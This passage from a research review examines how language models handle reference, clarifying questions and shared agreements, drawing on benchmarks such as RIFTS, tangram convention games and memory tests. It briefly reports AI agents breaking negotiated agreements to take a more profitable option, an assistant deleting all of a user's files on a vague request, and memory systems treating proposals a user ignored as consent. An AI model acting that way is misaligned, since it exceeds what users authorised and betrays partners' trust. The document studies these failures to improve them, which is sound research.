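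Cojocariu would probably not be satisfied, because the positive side of the view requires more than the right kind of selection. A cat that stalks a mouse is connected to it without any words. A child has seen, stroked and been scratched by cats before she learns the word "cat", and the word attaches to the pattern those encounters left. Cojocariu writes {CAT} for this pattern, which is private and comes only from experience, and ⟨cat⟩ for the public pattern of how people use the word. On this view, reference is the coordination between the two. A small child may be able to point and say "cat!" without being able to say what a cat is. A language model has only ⟨cat⟩, even though it can define a cat, compare it with a dog and write its natural history.

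According to Cojocariu, speakers must encounter things before they can refer to them. This can't be true of every word, because people refer to uranium and Napoleon, though hardly anyone has encountered uranium and nobody alive has met Napoleon. It is more plausible as a claim about a speaker's vocabulary as a whole.

Cojocariu has to defend the premise that reference needs experience. If it does, a text-only model's words don't refer unless the model has experiences of some kind, and nothing it writes could show that it has them. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that this changes the subject from what a state is about to what it is like to be in it. Edge detectors in the brain represent edges, but nobody supposes that each cell has an experience.

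### Profiles instead of hooks

All of these arguments treat reference as something a word either has or lacks. Rhee thinks this comes from a misleading picture of reference as a line from one word to one thing. Rhee replaces that picture with a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together lead a speaker to a particular thing.

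Someone who has lived in Paris has a profile for "Paris" that includes the smell of the metro and the way to the baker's. She also knows that Paris is the capital of France, and that a friend who says he just drove to Paris from Dallas must mean Paris, Texas. A text-trained model has none of the memories or smells, but it has many of the descriptions and inferences, and it can usually tell which Paris someone means. We can therefore say that the model has part of what a resident has, and ask how large that part is. Rhee calls the model's version of reference derivative and language-mediated, and doesn't claim that it is the same as human reference.

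Rhee also argues that a network can't store such a profile in one place, because it has to fit a vast number of profiles into a limited number of weights. Instead, it spreads each profile out and lets them overlap, and the context brings out the relevant one. As evidence, Rhee points to patterns of activity that researchers have found for particular people, places and facts. Anthropic's researchers found the best-known of these in 2024, in a version of the company's model Claude. It became active when text in several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also in response to pictures of the bridge. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

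Findings like this show that a profile can be a real part of how a model works, not just an observer's way of describing its answers, but they don't show that the profile is connected to anything in the world. A model surely has a rich profile for Sherlock Holmes too, with an address, a friend and a violin, and researchers might well find a pattern of activity for him, even though he never existed. The profile alone doesn't distinguish Holmes from the bridge, so Rhee still needs Mandelkern and Linzen's historical chains, and accepts them.

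Luke presents the opposite problem. His profile for "Peano" consists of one false sentence, yet he still refers to Peano, at least if Mandelkern and Linzen are right. A profile therefore seems to measure how much a speaker can do with a reference, such as noticing a mistake or telling two cities apart. A chatbot can do far more with "Peano" than Luke can, and could tell him that he has the wrong mathematician.

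## Do chatbots check that they have understood their users?

A chatbot that could correct Luke about Peano can still misunderstand what he wants to know. Chatbots seldom check for such misunderstandings, and nearly every study of the question since 2020 supports this. It is less clear that they should check much more often.

### Recovering from mistakes

Benotti and Blackburn argue that a key part of communicative grounding is making mistakes and recovering from them together. It is hard to tell whether speakers understand each other while a conversation goes smoothly, but when it breaks down, they have to work out what they meant. Even one-year-olds do this. If a baby asks for a doll and a frustrated adult hands over all the toys, the baby may pick out the doll and say "doll!" again. She already has the doll, but she also wants the adult to have understood her.

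In August 2020, Benotti and Blackburn tried to get a computer game to recover from a mistake. The game, AI Dungeon, was a text adventure that ran on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It described a stolen purse holding seven gold coins, but when the player asked how many coins there were, the answer was eighty-one. The player pointed out the contradiction and asked how many there really were, and the game produced a description of an inn. Benotti and Blackburn asked several times, but the game never produced a reply that addressed the contradiction, such as that the player had seen only some of the coins at first.

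Their other example comes from GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object in a picture the other has in mind. The questioner established that the target was one of four women at the back, began counting from right to left, and learned that it wasn't the first woman. The questioner then asked, "Is it the second one?" The program playing the other role wrongly answered no, although it answered the other nine questions correctly. The earlier turns had made "the second one" mean a woman at the back, whereas near the start of the game it would have meant a man in a more prominent row.

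These failures are from old systems, so they are weak evidence of what a current chatbot would do. An exchange with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot from the same year, illustrates a point that still applies: "I see" is good evidence of understanding only if the speaker goes on to act on it. The user asked about Blender and explained that he didn't mean the 3D software. The chatbot replied "Oh, I see." He then said that he meant the chatbot called Blender, and it told him that it liked to use Blender to make 3D models.

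Benotti and Blackburn therefore want researchers to judge a dialogue system partly by how many mistakes it can't recover from. That requires people to talk to the system at length. It is much easier to count how often a model's replies include a question or a statement that it understands.

### A model in the expert's place

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made such a count in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave the conversation up to that point to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had it write the next turn, so that the model and the human were responding to the same words.

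GPT-4 then labelled three kinds of grounding act: questions about what the other person meant, follow-up questions asking for more information, and turns that only acknowledged what the other person had said. In one lesson, a student mentioned being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher checked, "Oh, like a head girl?" The model told the student that this was great to hear and a big responsibility.

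On average, the model's turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9 per cent of their turns, compared with 10.8 per cent for the model. They responded with only an acknowledgement in 12.9 per cent of turns, compared with 1.1 per cent for the model, and asked clarifying questions in 3.1 per cent, while the model asked none.

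The gap varied a lot, however. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions almost exactly as often as the teachers. Some of the gap in acknowledgements comes from how they were defined. A turn counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so a turn in which the model wrote that it could understand why someone felt sad and then went straight on to advice didn't count.

Shaikh and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge users' statements. In the emotional support conversations, it then asked follow-up questions in 42.3 per cent of turns, about 1.5 times as often as the human supporters. The researchers concluded that the prompt made it overdo these responses without much improving their timing. That is right for clarifying questions, since the few it asked matched the human supporters' timing no better than chance. The result looks more encouraging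 for follow-up questions, where agreement with the supporters, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Pairs of human counsellors who independently continued the same conversations agreed with each other at only about 0.36.

### Did preference training make it worse?

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that models ask few questions because developers train them on comparisons between single answers. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset often used for this, 18.4 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. Training on these comparisons therefore slightly favours answers without questions.

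To test the effect, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback's preferences. They report that preference training "erodes" conversational grounding. These are their results for emotional support, where "agreement" is Cohen's kappa between the model's grounding acts and those of the original supporters:

| Act | Human supporters' rate | Model's rate before preference training | Model's rate after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
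|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After preference training, the model asked fewer follow-up questions, but it acknowledged more and asked about twice as many clarifying questions, though still very few. For all three of these grounding acts, its agreement with the human supporters about when to use them fell. Each drop is small compared with its margin of error, but agreement also declined fairly steadily over the course of training, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

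A set of Llama models trained on human preferences gave a similar result. Follow-up questions fell from 15.2 per cent of turns to about 11 or 12 per cent, depending on the training method. The rate of clarifying questions hardly changed, though it rose slightly with one method. Agreement with people fell for every act. Preference training therefore made these models less inclined to ask for more information and worse at judging when a person would have checked, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that it erodes grounding.

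### Who asks in real conversations

A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), examined real conversations with chatbots. These came from Bing Chat logs and from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of OpenAI models agreed to share in return for free access. A language model labelled the grounding acts, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

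The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, and their users did so in 6 per cent. The researchers therefore describe language models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, though the humans in this comparison are the users. The study also included MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those human assistants clarified in 2 per cent of their turns too. The threefold difference therefore doesn't show that chatbots clarify less than people would in the same role.

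The conversations with human assistants went better, with users correcting their assistant in 3 per cent of turns, compared with 18 per cent for chatbots. One possible reason is that human assistants asked more follow-up questions. Users asked 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants did, and 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did. Another possible reason is that the tasks differed, which Shaikh and colleagues warn makes direct comparison difficult.

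The chatbots tended to say too much instead of asking. In 45 per cent of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, such as a plan for writing a story along with the story, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. They also acknowledged requests more often than people did, whereas GPT-3.5 had done so less often. The definitions probably explain this difference, because this study counted an opening like "I can help you write a story" as an acknowledgement even when the story followed.

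Problems also tended to recur. In WildChat, the chance that a user would begin by signalling a problem, for instance by correcting or rephrasing something, was 0.12, compared with 0.30 if the user's previous turn had signalled one. For Bing Chat the figures were 0.08 and 0.32. One misunderstanding may lead to another. But some requests are harder for a chatbot than others, which would produce runs of corrections even if no failure caused the next, and the logs can't separate the two explanations.

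### A test that rewards asking

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 requests, from the WildChat logs. They trained a small model to predict, from the request alone, what the user would do next, and chose requests for which its prediction was correct and confident. A chatbot should ask a follow-up question if the model predicted that the user would ask for more, and a clarifying question if it predicted a correction or a clarification. The remaining requests needed neither kind of question.

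On a test set of 578 requests, seven models averaged 23 per cent, with GPT-4o scoring 25 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27 per cent. On average, the models were right on about 96 per cent of the requests that did not require them to ask a question and about 2 per cent of those that did. A program that never asked a question would have scored 24 per cent, about the same as the best-known models of the time, because 139 of the requests did not require one.

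The researchers then used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask a question. The model's score rose to 54 per cent, which shows that it could ask when prompted. But the score overstates how well the method works, because a forecaster of the same design had selected the test requests, choosing those for which its predictions were most confident. On ordinary requests, the forecaster was only modestly better than guessing.

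The benchmark also gives credit for asking the right *kind* of question, without testing whether the question was good. And for some requests, it isn't obvious that a question is needed. A short list of common causes might be exactly what someone asking "What causes tailbone pain?" wanted, but the benchmark treats that request as needing clarification.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, at least some products were asking users for clarification fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, but it cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary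 or badly timed. Not all of the stops were checks on what the user meant. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Agents that write research reports ask for clarification much less often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took questions from three benchmarks and removed details such as the population, the technical terms or the kind of answer wanted. When they removed all of these, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked the user for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. In 55 to 74 per cent, it gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Two smaller agents built for research asked in at most 2 per cent of cases.

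One of the original questions was about using the nebulised drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsils, one of the smaller agents wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user needed fell by half. Across the study, however, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before. The reports still had the epistemic grounding that companies advertise, even though they answered a question the user hadn't asked.

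Wen and colleagues found that when an agent noticed the gap, stated an assumption and carried on, its answer usually lost more quality than when it noticed nothing. Agents may state assumptions mostly when a question is especially vague, so this finding doesn't show that stating them is harmful.

Noticing that a question is ambiguous and asking about it are separate abilities. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given relevant documents. But many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous,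 so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests.

A newer model may also start asking questions but stop too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which the animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough if it is a shark. If it is a penguin, the player also has to find out whether it lays eggs and has feathers. The researchers built 5,251 problems in fields from logic to medicine, each with a known amount of missing information, and used them to test models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

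The models generally recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often answered before they had enough information. They could solve the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their weakness was in asking for them.

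Other models ask too much. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, used a language model to judge the questions that agents asked a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked questions, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. Simply counting questions would make GPT-5.2 look better at grounding than it was.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Benotti and Blackburn wanted. It tests whether a model makes the right kind of move at the right point in a conversation, including repair after a misunderstanding. All its patterns come from research on how people talk. The seven models tested had measurable shortcomings.

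### Training models to ask

If models ask too few questions because developers reward single answers, an obvious remedy is to reward whole conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers first train a model to simulate the user, then have an assistant practise with it. The assistant is rewarded for completing the user's task, so asking a question increases its reward only if the question helps with the task. The simulated user also produces private thoughts and reactions, which the researchers turn into coaching notes on each of the assistant's replies. The notes are available only in training, so the assistant has to learn to respond well without them.

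A question also costs the user something. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a simulated user receives an ambiguous question together with its intended reading, which the assistant can't see. The assistant can ask for clarification, answer directly, or give answers for several readings at once. Each clarifying question reduces its reward by α. If asking would raise the expected accuracy by δ, then asking beats answering directly when

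α < δ.

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the assistant would answer correctly if it knew which one the user meant. A guess is right half the time, so δ is 0.5. Asking is worthwhile if α is 0.1 but not if it is 0.6. Answering both readings may be better, since the user can pick the relevant part without another exchange.

The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses reports of software problems from which researchers had removed information. It counts a question as answerable if the information it asks for is in the original report but not in the shortened one. By this standard, an agent gains nothing by asking for something the user has already said or is unlikely to know.

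Training with simulated users has a weakness, at least when the simulated user has a precise intention from the start, because real users may not have one. Wen and colleagues studied three junior researchers who rewrote their questions after unsatisfactory answers, and 176 of 203 final questions contained information that the first version lacked. Some of the researchers may have left this information out by accident, but others may have learned what they wanted to ask only by reading an unsatisfactory answer.

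Ordinary benchmarks still favour guessing because they give no credit for asking a clarifying question, even when one is needed. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, found that between 16 and more than 50 per cent of the questions in several widely used benchmarks were underspecified.

### Is it better to answer first?

Someone could defend chatbots' habit of answering at once with Clark and Brennan's own theory, in which speakers try to minimise their *combined* effort. It makes sense for a human expert who may need an hour to draft a letter to ask first what it is for, but a chatbot can draft it in seconds. If the draft is wrong, the user may find it easier to see why than to answer questions about a letter that doesn't exist yet. On this view, the rate at which human experts ask questions is the wrong target for a chatbot.

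The trade-off is easy to write down. Let *q* be the user's effort in answering a question, *r* her effort in reading a wrong answer and correcting it, and *p* the chance that the chatbot's guess is wrong. If a question would settle the matter, asking takes less effort when

*q* < *p* × *r*.

Suppose the question takes her 10 seconds to answer and a wrong paragraph takes 40 seconds to read and correct. The chatbot should ask only if its guess has more than a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. For a report that takes ten minutes to read, the threshold falls to about 1.7 per cent. The defence is therefore fairly good for a chatbot that writes short answers, but poor for a research agent. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about people who discover what was missing only after reading a lengthy report, and then have to work out what went wrong and start the research again.

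Over-answering can be defended in the same way. A reply that covers three likely readings may save the user from having to answer a clarifying question, and Shaikh and colleagues class over-answering as a perhaps inefficient way to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. It saves effort only if the reply is short enough that the user can find the right part faster than they could have answered a question. The WildChat study didn't measure how long users spent reading or correcting replies, so the 45 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the extra text was wasted.

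The calculation also depends on the user noticing the mistake. The person who asked about tonsils would probably notice a report on lungs, but someone who asks about a treatment for children may not notice that all the evidence comes from adults. She then spends no effort correcting the misunderstanding, but she may act on the wrong answer.

Some mistakes can't be undone. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

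## Do dialogue systems keep and use what has been agreed?

If a chatbot asks which files it may delete, it has to remember the answer and let it guide what it says and does later, perhaps weeks later. Just acknowledging the answer isn't enough. BlenderBot replied "I see" just before it repeated its mistake. *Frame of Reference* therefore tests whether a system can later refer back to what the speakers established. Recent tests suggest that models often have the relevant information but fail to use it. They are especially bad at distinguishing an agreement from a suggestion that nobody took up.

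### Where the information goes

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people talk to it, so anything it uses from earlier in a conversation has to be in its *context*, the text it receives before it writes each reply. In a short conversation, the chatbot's software puts everything both sides have written in the context.

But models accept only a limited number of tokens, and long inputs are slow and expensive, so developers also use shorter substitutes for the full conversation. A model can write a *summary* of it. With *retrieval*, software stores the conversation as separate passages and gives the model the ones that best match the user's latest message. A *structured record* is a database of the things people mentioned, who mentioned them and how those things are related.

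*Frame of Reference* uses 400 questions to compare these methods on Meetup and Spot the Difference, the two collections of dialogues that Mohapatra and colleagues annotated. The questions identify a thing by its relation to something else. In a dialogue with several sofas, for example, a question might be about the colour of the sofa in the room in front of the bathroom. Other questions depend on what a speaker implied. If your partner asks whether your bathroom has a pink towel, you can infer that they have seen a bathroom with one. People answered 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly in a validation study.

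The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged over four types of question:

| What the model received | Meetup | Spot the Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue | 37.5% | 33.0% |
| A summary | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Passages that matched the question's words | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| Passages that matched its meaning | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| A structured record | 35.0% | 17.5% |

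Retrieval did worst, probably because one passage may mention the sofa while another explains where the room is, and the question may match neither very well. The structured record stores such relations, and on Meetup it did almost as well as the whole dialogue. The record did worse than a summary on Spot the Difference, where two people look at nearly identical pictures. The system often merged the two pictures into one, so it lost track of which person could see what.

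The top row shows that storage is only part of the problem, because the model had the whole dialogue and still answered most questions wrongly. When the researchers added worked examples and told it to keep the two speakers' information apart, its averages rose to 55.5 and 46 per cent.

They also tried to train the model to write better structured records by rewarding it when a later step used the record to answer a question correctly. This made the records worse. The later step could fail with a good record or answer correctly by chance with a bad one, so the reward didn't reliably reflect the record's quality.

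Larger, newer models would probably score much higher on these questions. The dialogues were also short enough to fit in the models' contexts, but the researchers withheld the full text to imitate a longer conversation. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often a current chatbot forgets.

### Agreeing on names for pictures

Picture-description games test whether a model uses the history of a single conversation. Players need both kinds of grounding. A player has to see that a figure looks like an ice skater and judge whether her partner will know which figure "the ice skater" means. People who play repeatedly settle on short names, as the Stanford students did with their tangrams.

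*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five models did the same with four similar photographs, each of which came up six times. As a listener, GPT-4 became more accurate as the game went on, even though people's descriptions got shorter, much as human listeners do. As speakers, none of the models became more efficient without being told to, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus even wrote longer descriptions in later rounds. When told to write shorter ones, these three did so but kept changing the words, so the listener had to interpret each description afresh. They came close to the human pattern only when they were also told to reuse their earlier words.

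Reusing words matters because a short name may be clear only to someone who knows its history. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), models read transcripts of human tangram games and guessed which figure each description referred to. When the researchers shuffled or removed the earlier turns, the models generally did worse on descriptions from later rounds, when the players had developed their own names for the figures.

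One explanation for the long descriptions is that models are not penalised for using extra words. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, changed this by having two models play the game together. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. When the trained speaker then played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41 per cent shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. Rewarding both success and brevity was necessary. Training for success alone made the descriptions 7 per cent longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made them less successful.

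Two studies from early 2026 tested models without this training, and paired people and AIs in every combination. In Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, one player described twelve baskets in order and the other arranged them to match. The AI was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, and its context included the whole dialogue. In Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, the players took turns describing ten tangrams and learned after each turn whether the guess was right. The AI was GPT-5 with a little reasoning. The table shows how accuracy changed from the first round to the last:

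| Pair | Zeng and colleagues, four rounds | Jones and colleagues, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
| Two AIs | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| A person and an AI | When the AI described: 85% at first, then down about 15 points a round. When the person described: no improvement | 54% to about 70% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". That seems too strong. The AI sometimes began to describe the baskets in the wrong order, which would lower accuracy however well the pair had agreed on names. In a few extra games between two AIs with reasoning switched on, accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 per cent. These games suggest that switching off reasoning may have caused much of the decline, though there were at most two games at each setting.

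The rise from 56 to 99 per cent in the other study is hard to explain unless the AIs were using their shared history. Yet their descriptions only shortened from 58 words to 56, while human pairs' descriptions shortened from 20 words to 6. Because a pair can get better at understanding each other without becoming more concise, length alone is a poor test of common ground in machines.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, but they were still less accurate and reused fewer words. The researchers suspect that people and models interpret the figures differently. Without these instructions, 5 per cent of descriptions between two AIs were mainly analogies, and most of the rest described shapes at least partly. Between two people, 68 per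 cent were mainly analogies. If "leaping dancer" suggests one figure to the model and another to its partner, the pair also has a semantic grounding problem, which a better memory for agreed names would not solve.

Other studies judge agreement by how often partners use the same words. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, show why this can mislead. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game, in which the agents succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds. They then created false pairs by combining rounds from agents who had described the same figure to different partners, and did the same with recordings of 42 human pairs. For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared phrase were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in false ones. For GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained one in both real and false pairs. Two copies of a model may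 use the same words because they are copies, without having agreed on anything.

This doesn't prove that the agents made no use of their history. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared phrase, and the measure could hardly show a difference. The games also stopped whenever an agent gave away the answer, so each figure came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, which left few chances to settle on a name. But *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell with similar results over six rounds. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent, while pairs of five leading models formed no comparable conventions.

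### Agreeing on what to do

Two partners may also agree on a plan that each must then act on. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, 40 people each solved a series of puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner, the Helper, could see a pattern of four pieces and had to tell the other, the Worker, which of 24 pieces to place and where. The same four pieces came up in four puzzles in a row, so a pair that kept track of them should have needed less discussion and made fewer mistakes.

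The pairs' accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles. In one session, a person told the AI to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the AI placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the instruction. The paper describes this as "forgetting", but the AI could also have taken the instruction to apply only to the earlier puzzle, and it could have asked whether to rotate the piece again.

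In half of the sessions, the Helper couldn't see the Worker's progress. Human pairs in earlier research talked more in this situation to make up for what they couldn't see. The pairs with GPT-4.1 solved fewer puzzles, yet asked for clarification and corrected each other less. When one person asked "is that right?", the AI replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece. Most of the remaining messages were like "done" and "ok". These count as acceptances in Clark and Schaefer's sense, but they are weak evidence of understanding when a pair has stopped checking.

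People did most of the adapting. The AI's software identified each piece by a number, and once the AI mentioned these numbers, some people started using them too ("put ID0 on 0,0").

AI agents can also break agreements with each other. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had two agents share a limited supply of resources. Each agent had private projects that needed specific amounts of each resource, such as three units of wood and two of stone. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then chose their purchases separately. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information.

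When the agents' goals conflicted most, they earned 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward if they could send messages and 18 per cent if they couldn't. But the agents asked for too much in 15.7 per cent of all rounds. A language model that labelled the transcripts found a broken agreement in 41.7 per cent of those rounds.

Some agents worked out their purchases from scratch, without mentioning in their private reasoning the split they had just proposed. Others dropped the agreed plan when they noticed an option that would earn them more. The second failure may have nothing to do with common ground, because an agent can remember a promise and still break it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two kinds of failure.

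In another 120 games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen could see each other's projects from the start, so each agent knew what its partner wanted. They asked for too much in fewer rounds (8.1 per cent, compared with 12.3), but broke agreements almost as often (13.8 per cent, compared with 14.8).

An agent can also stick to an earlier plan for too long. When goals were fully compatible, Qwen agents that kept the same partner repeated a poor division in 31 of the 51 cases where they could have improved on it. When the researchers erased one agent's memory after every round, this happened in only 5 of 24 cases. Having to negotiate again apparently gave the agents a chance to find a better division.

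### Memory from one conversation to the next

A chatbot that will talk about anything starts with almost no personal common ground. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, argue that this narrows conversations, although developers expect the opposite. Two people at a bus stop know that they are making small talk to pass the time, but someone opening a chat window has no shared past with the chatbot and may not know what it can do or what the conversation is for.

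In an earlier study, the same researchers classified a sample of chats with Meena, a Google chatbot, and found that almost all were small talk. Google had also connected employees at random and told them to talk about anything, and almost all of those chats were small talk too. The setting therefore seems to have mattered more than whether one partner was a machine. An open setting can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Raters judged BlenderBot about as good as a human partner in such a setting, but it did much worse than a person when a tester tried to make plans or decisions with it.

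Many chatbots now have *persistent memory*: they store information from one conversation and use it in later ones. This gives them some of the shared history they lacked, so the packing-list chatbot could still ask about "the one you bought in Lisbon" months later. Skantze and Doğruöz thought that repeated conversations could build common ground, but doubted that people would come back without a reason. This is less of a concern for chatbots used for work, because each new task gives people a reason to return.

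Even so, a chatbot can't learn everything about the current conversation from what it remembers about the user. A librarian might ask a student whether a question is for homework, and the student's answer may differ from last week's. The user also doesn't learn what the chatbot knows just because it remembers her.

A system's memory can also be wrong in a way that ordinary memory tests miss. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining future sales pitches for the user. In one version of the history, the user accepts. In the other, she moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if she accepted the arrangement and ask her if she didn't respond. It scores a point only if it gets both versions right,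 so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores nothing.

The researchers tested four fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, with four memory systems and with the full text of the earlier conversations. The best combination scored 0.23. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Scores can fall below that because an assistant that heavily favours either acting or asking rarely gets both versions right.

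The best of these combinations used a memory system called LangMem, which scored 0.75 on an existing test of whether a system tracks a user's changing preferences. A system can therefore record that a user dislikes sales pitches without recording whether she has authorised it to decline them.

Storing more information could make a system worse at keeping to what was agreed. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one system's memory, the share of ignored proposals that it carried out rose from 26 to 53 per cent. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped. The model DeepSeek-Flash scored 0.07 with the proposals alone and 0.41 with their status as well. It reached 0.73 in a separate test in which it also reasoned before acting.

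The systems failed at different points. In 46 per cent of LangMem's errors, it had not stored the information. When models had the full history, the evidence was available to them in 71 per cent of their errors. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored some of the assistant's proposals that the user had ignored, and recorded between 86 and 100 per cent of these as confirmed information or facts about the user.

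Under Stalnaker's rule, an assertion joins the common ground unless someone rejects it. An assistant that applied this rule to proposals would make a similar mistake. Clark and Schaefer's acceptance phase doesn't prevent the mistake, because it establishes only that the listener has understood. If a user understands an offer but changes the subject, it is common ground that the assistant made the offer, but not that she agreed to it.

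Real users are often less clear than those in the scenarios. In the WildChat logs, they accepted 41.3 per cent of assistants' proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24.3 per cent at all. In a further test by Chen and colleagues, agents responded similarly to implicit acceptance and to no uptake. Asking every time would be safe but tiresome, so an assistant has to judge how much evidence of agreement each action needs.

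The researchers' remedy is a *grounding ledger*, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the other side accepted it, when it applies and the words that serve as evidence. A separate check consults the ledger before any action with serious consequences. With the full history available, this raised DeepSeek's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 0.13 to 0.49. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a similar record for a tangram game, with separate lists for names the players have agreed on, are still negotiating or have ruled out.

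Even an accurate ledger is only one side's record, and for Lewis, common ground needs a basis that both sides know they share. Suppose the user agreed in May that the assistant could decline sales pitches, but has since forgotten, or doesn't realise that the assistant stored her answer. The ledger is correct, yet she doesn't expect the assistant to act on it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark can't detect this, because its histories are synthetic and it scores only what the assistant does.

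A chatbot could bring its record closer to common ground by letting the user read and correct it. It could also mention the agreement the first time it applies: "In May you said I could decline these. Shall I?" If the user says yes, both have recent evidence of the agreement, and she knows the chatbot will decline the next sales pitch.

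## Does grounding of either kind show that a dialogue system understands?

Suppose an assistant remembers what its user agreed to in May, checks that she still wants it, and acts on her answer. It does much of what an attentive person would do, but it is harder to say whether it understands her. People use "it understands" to make several different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

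### Four claims

Someone who says that the packing-list chatbot understands "the blue mug" may mean that its internal states are about mugs, that its word "mug" means what other English speakers mean by it, that it has grasped what this woman wants, or that it is conscious. The examples in the table show how one of these can be true when another is false.

| Claim | Something it is true of | Kind of grounding that bears on it |
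|---|---|---|
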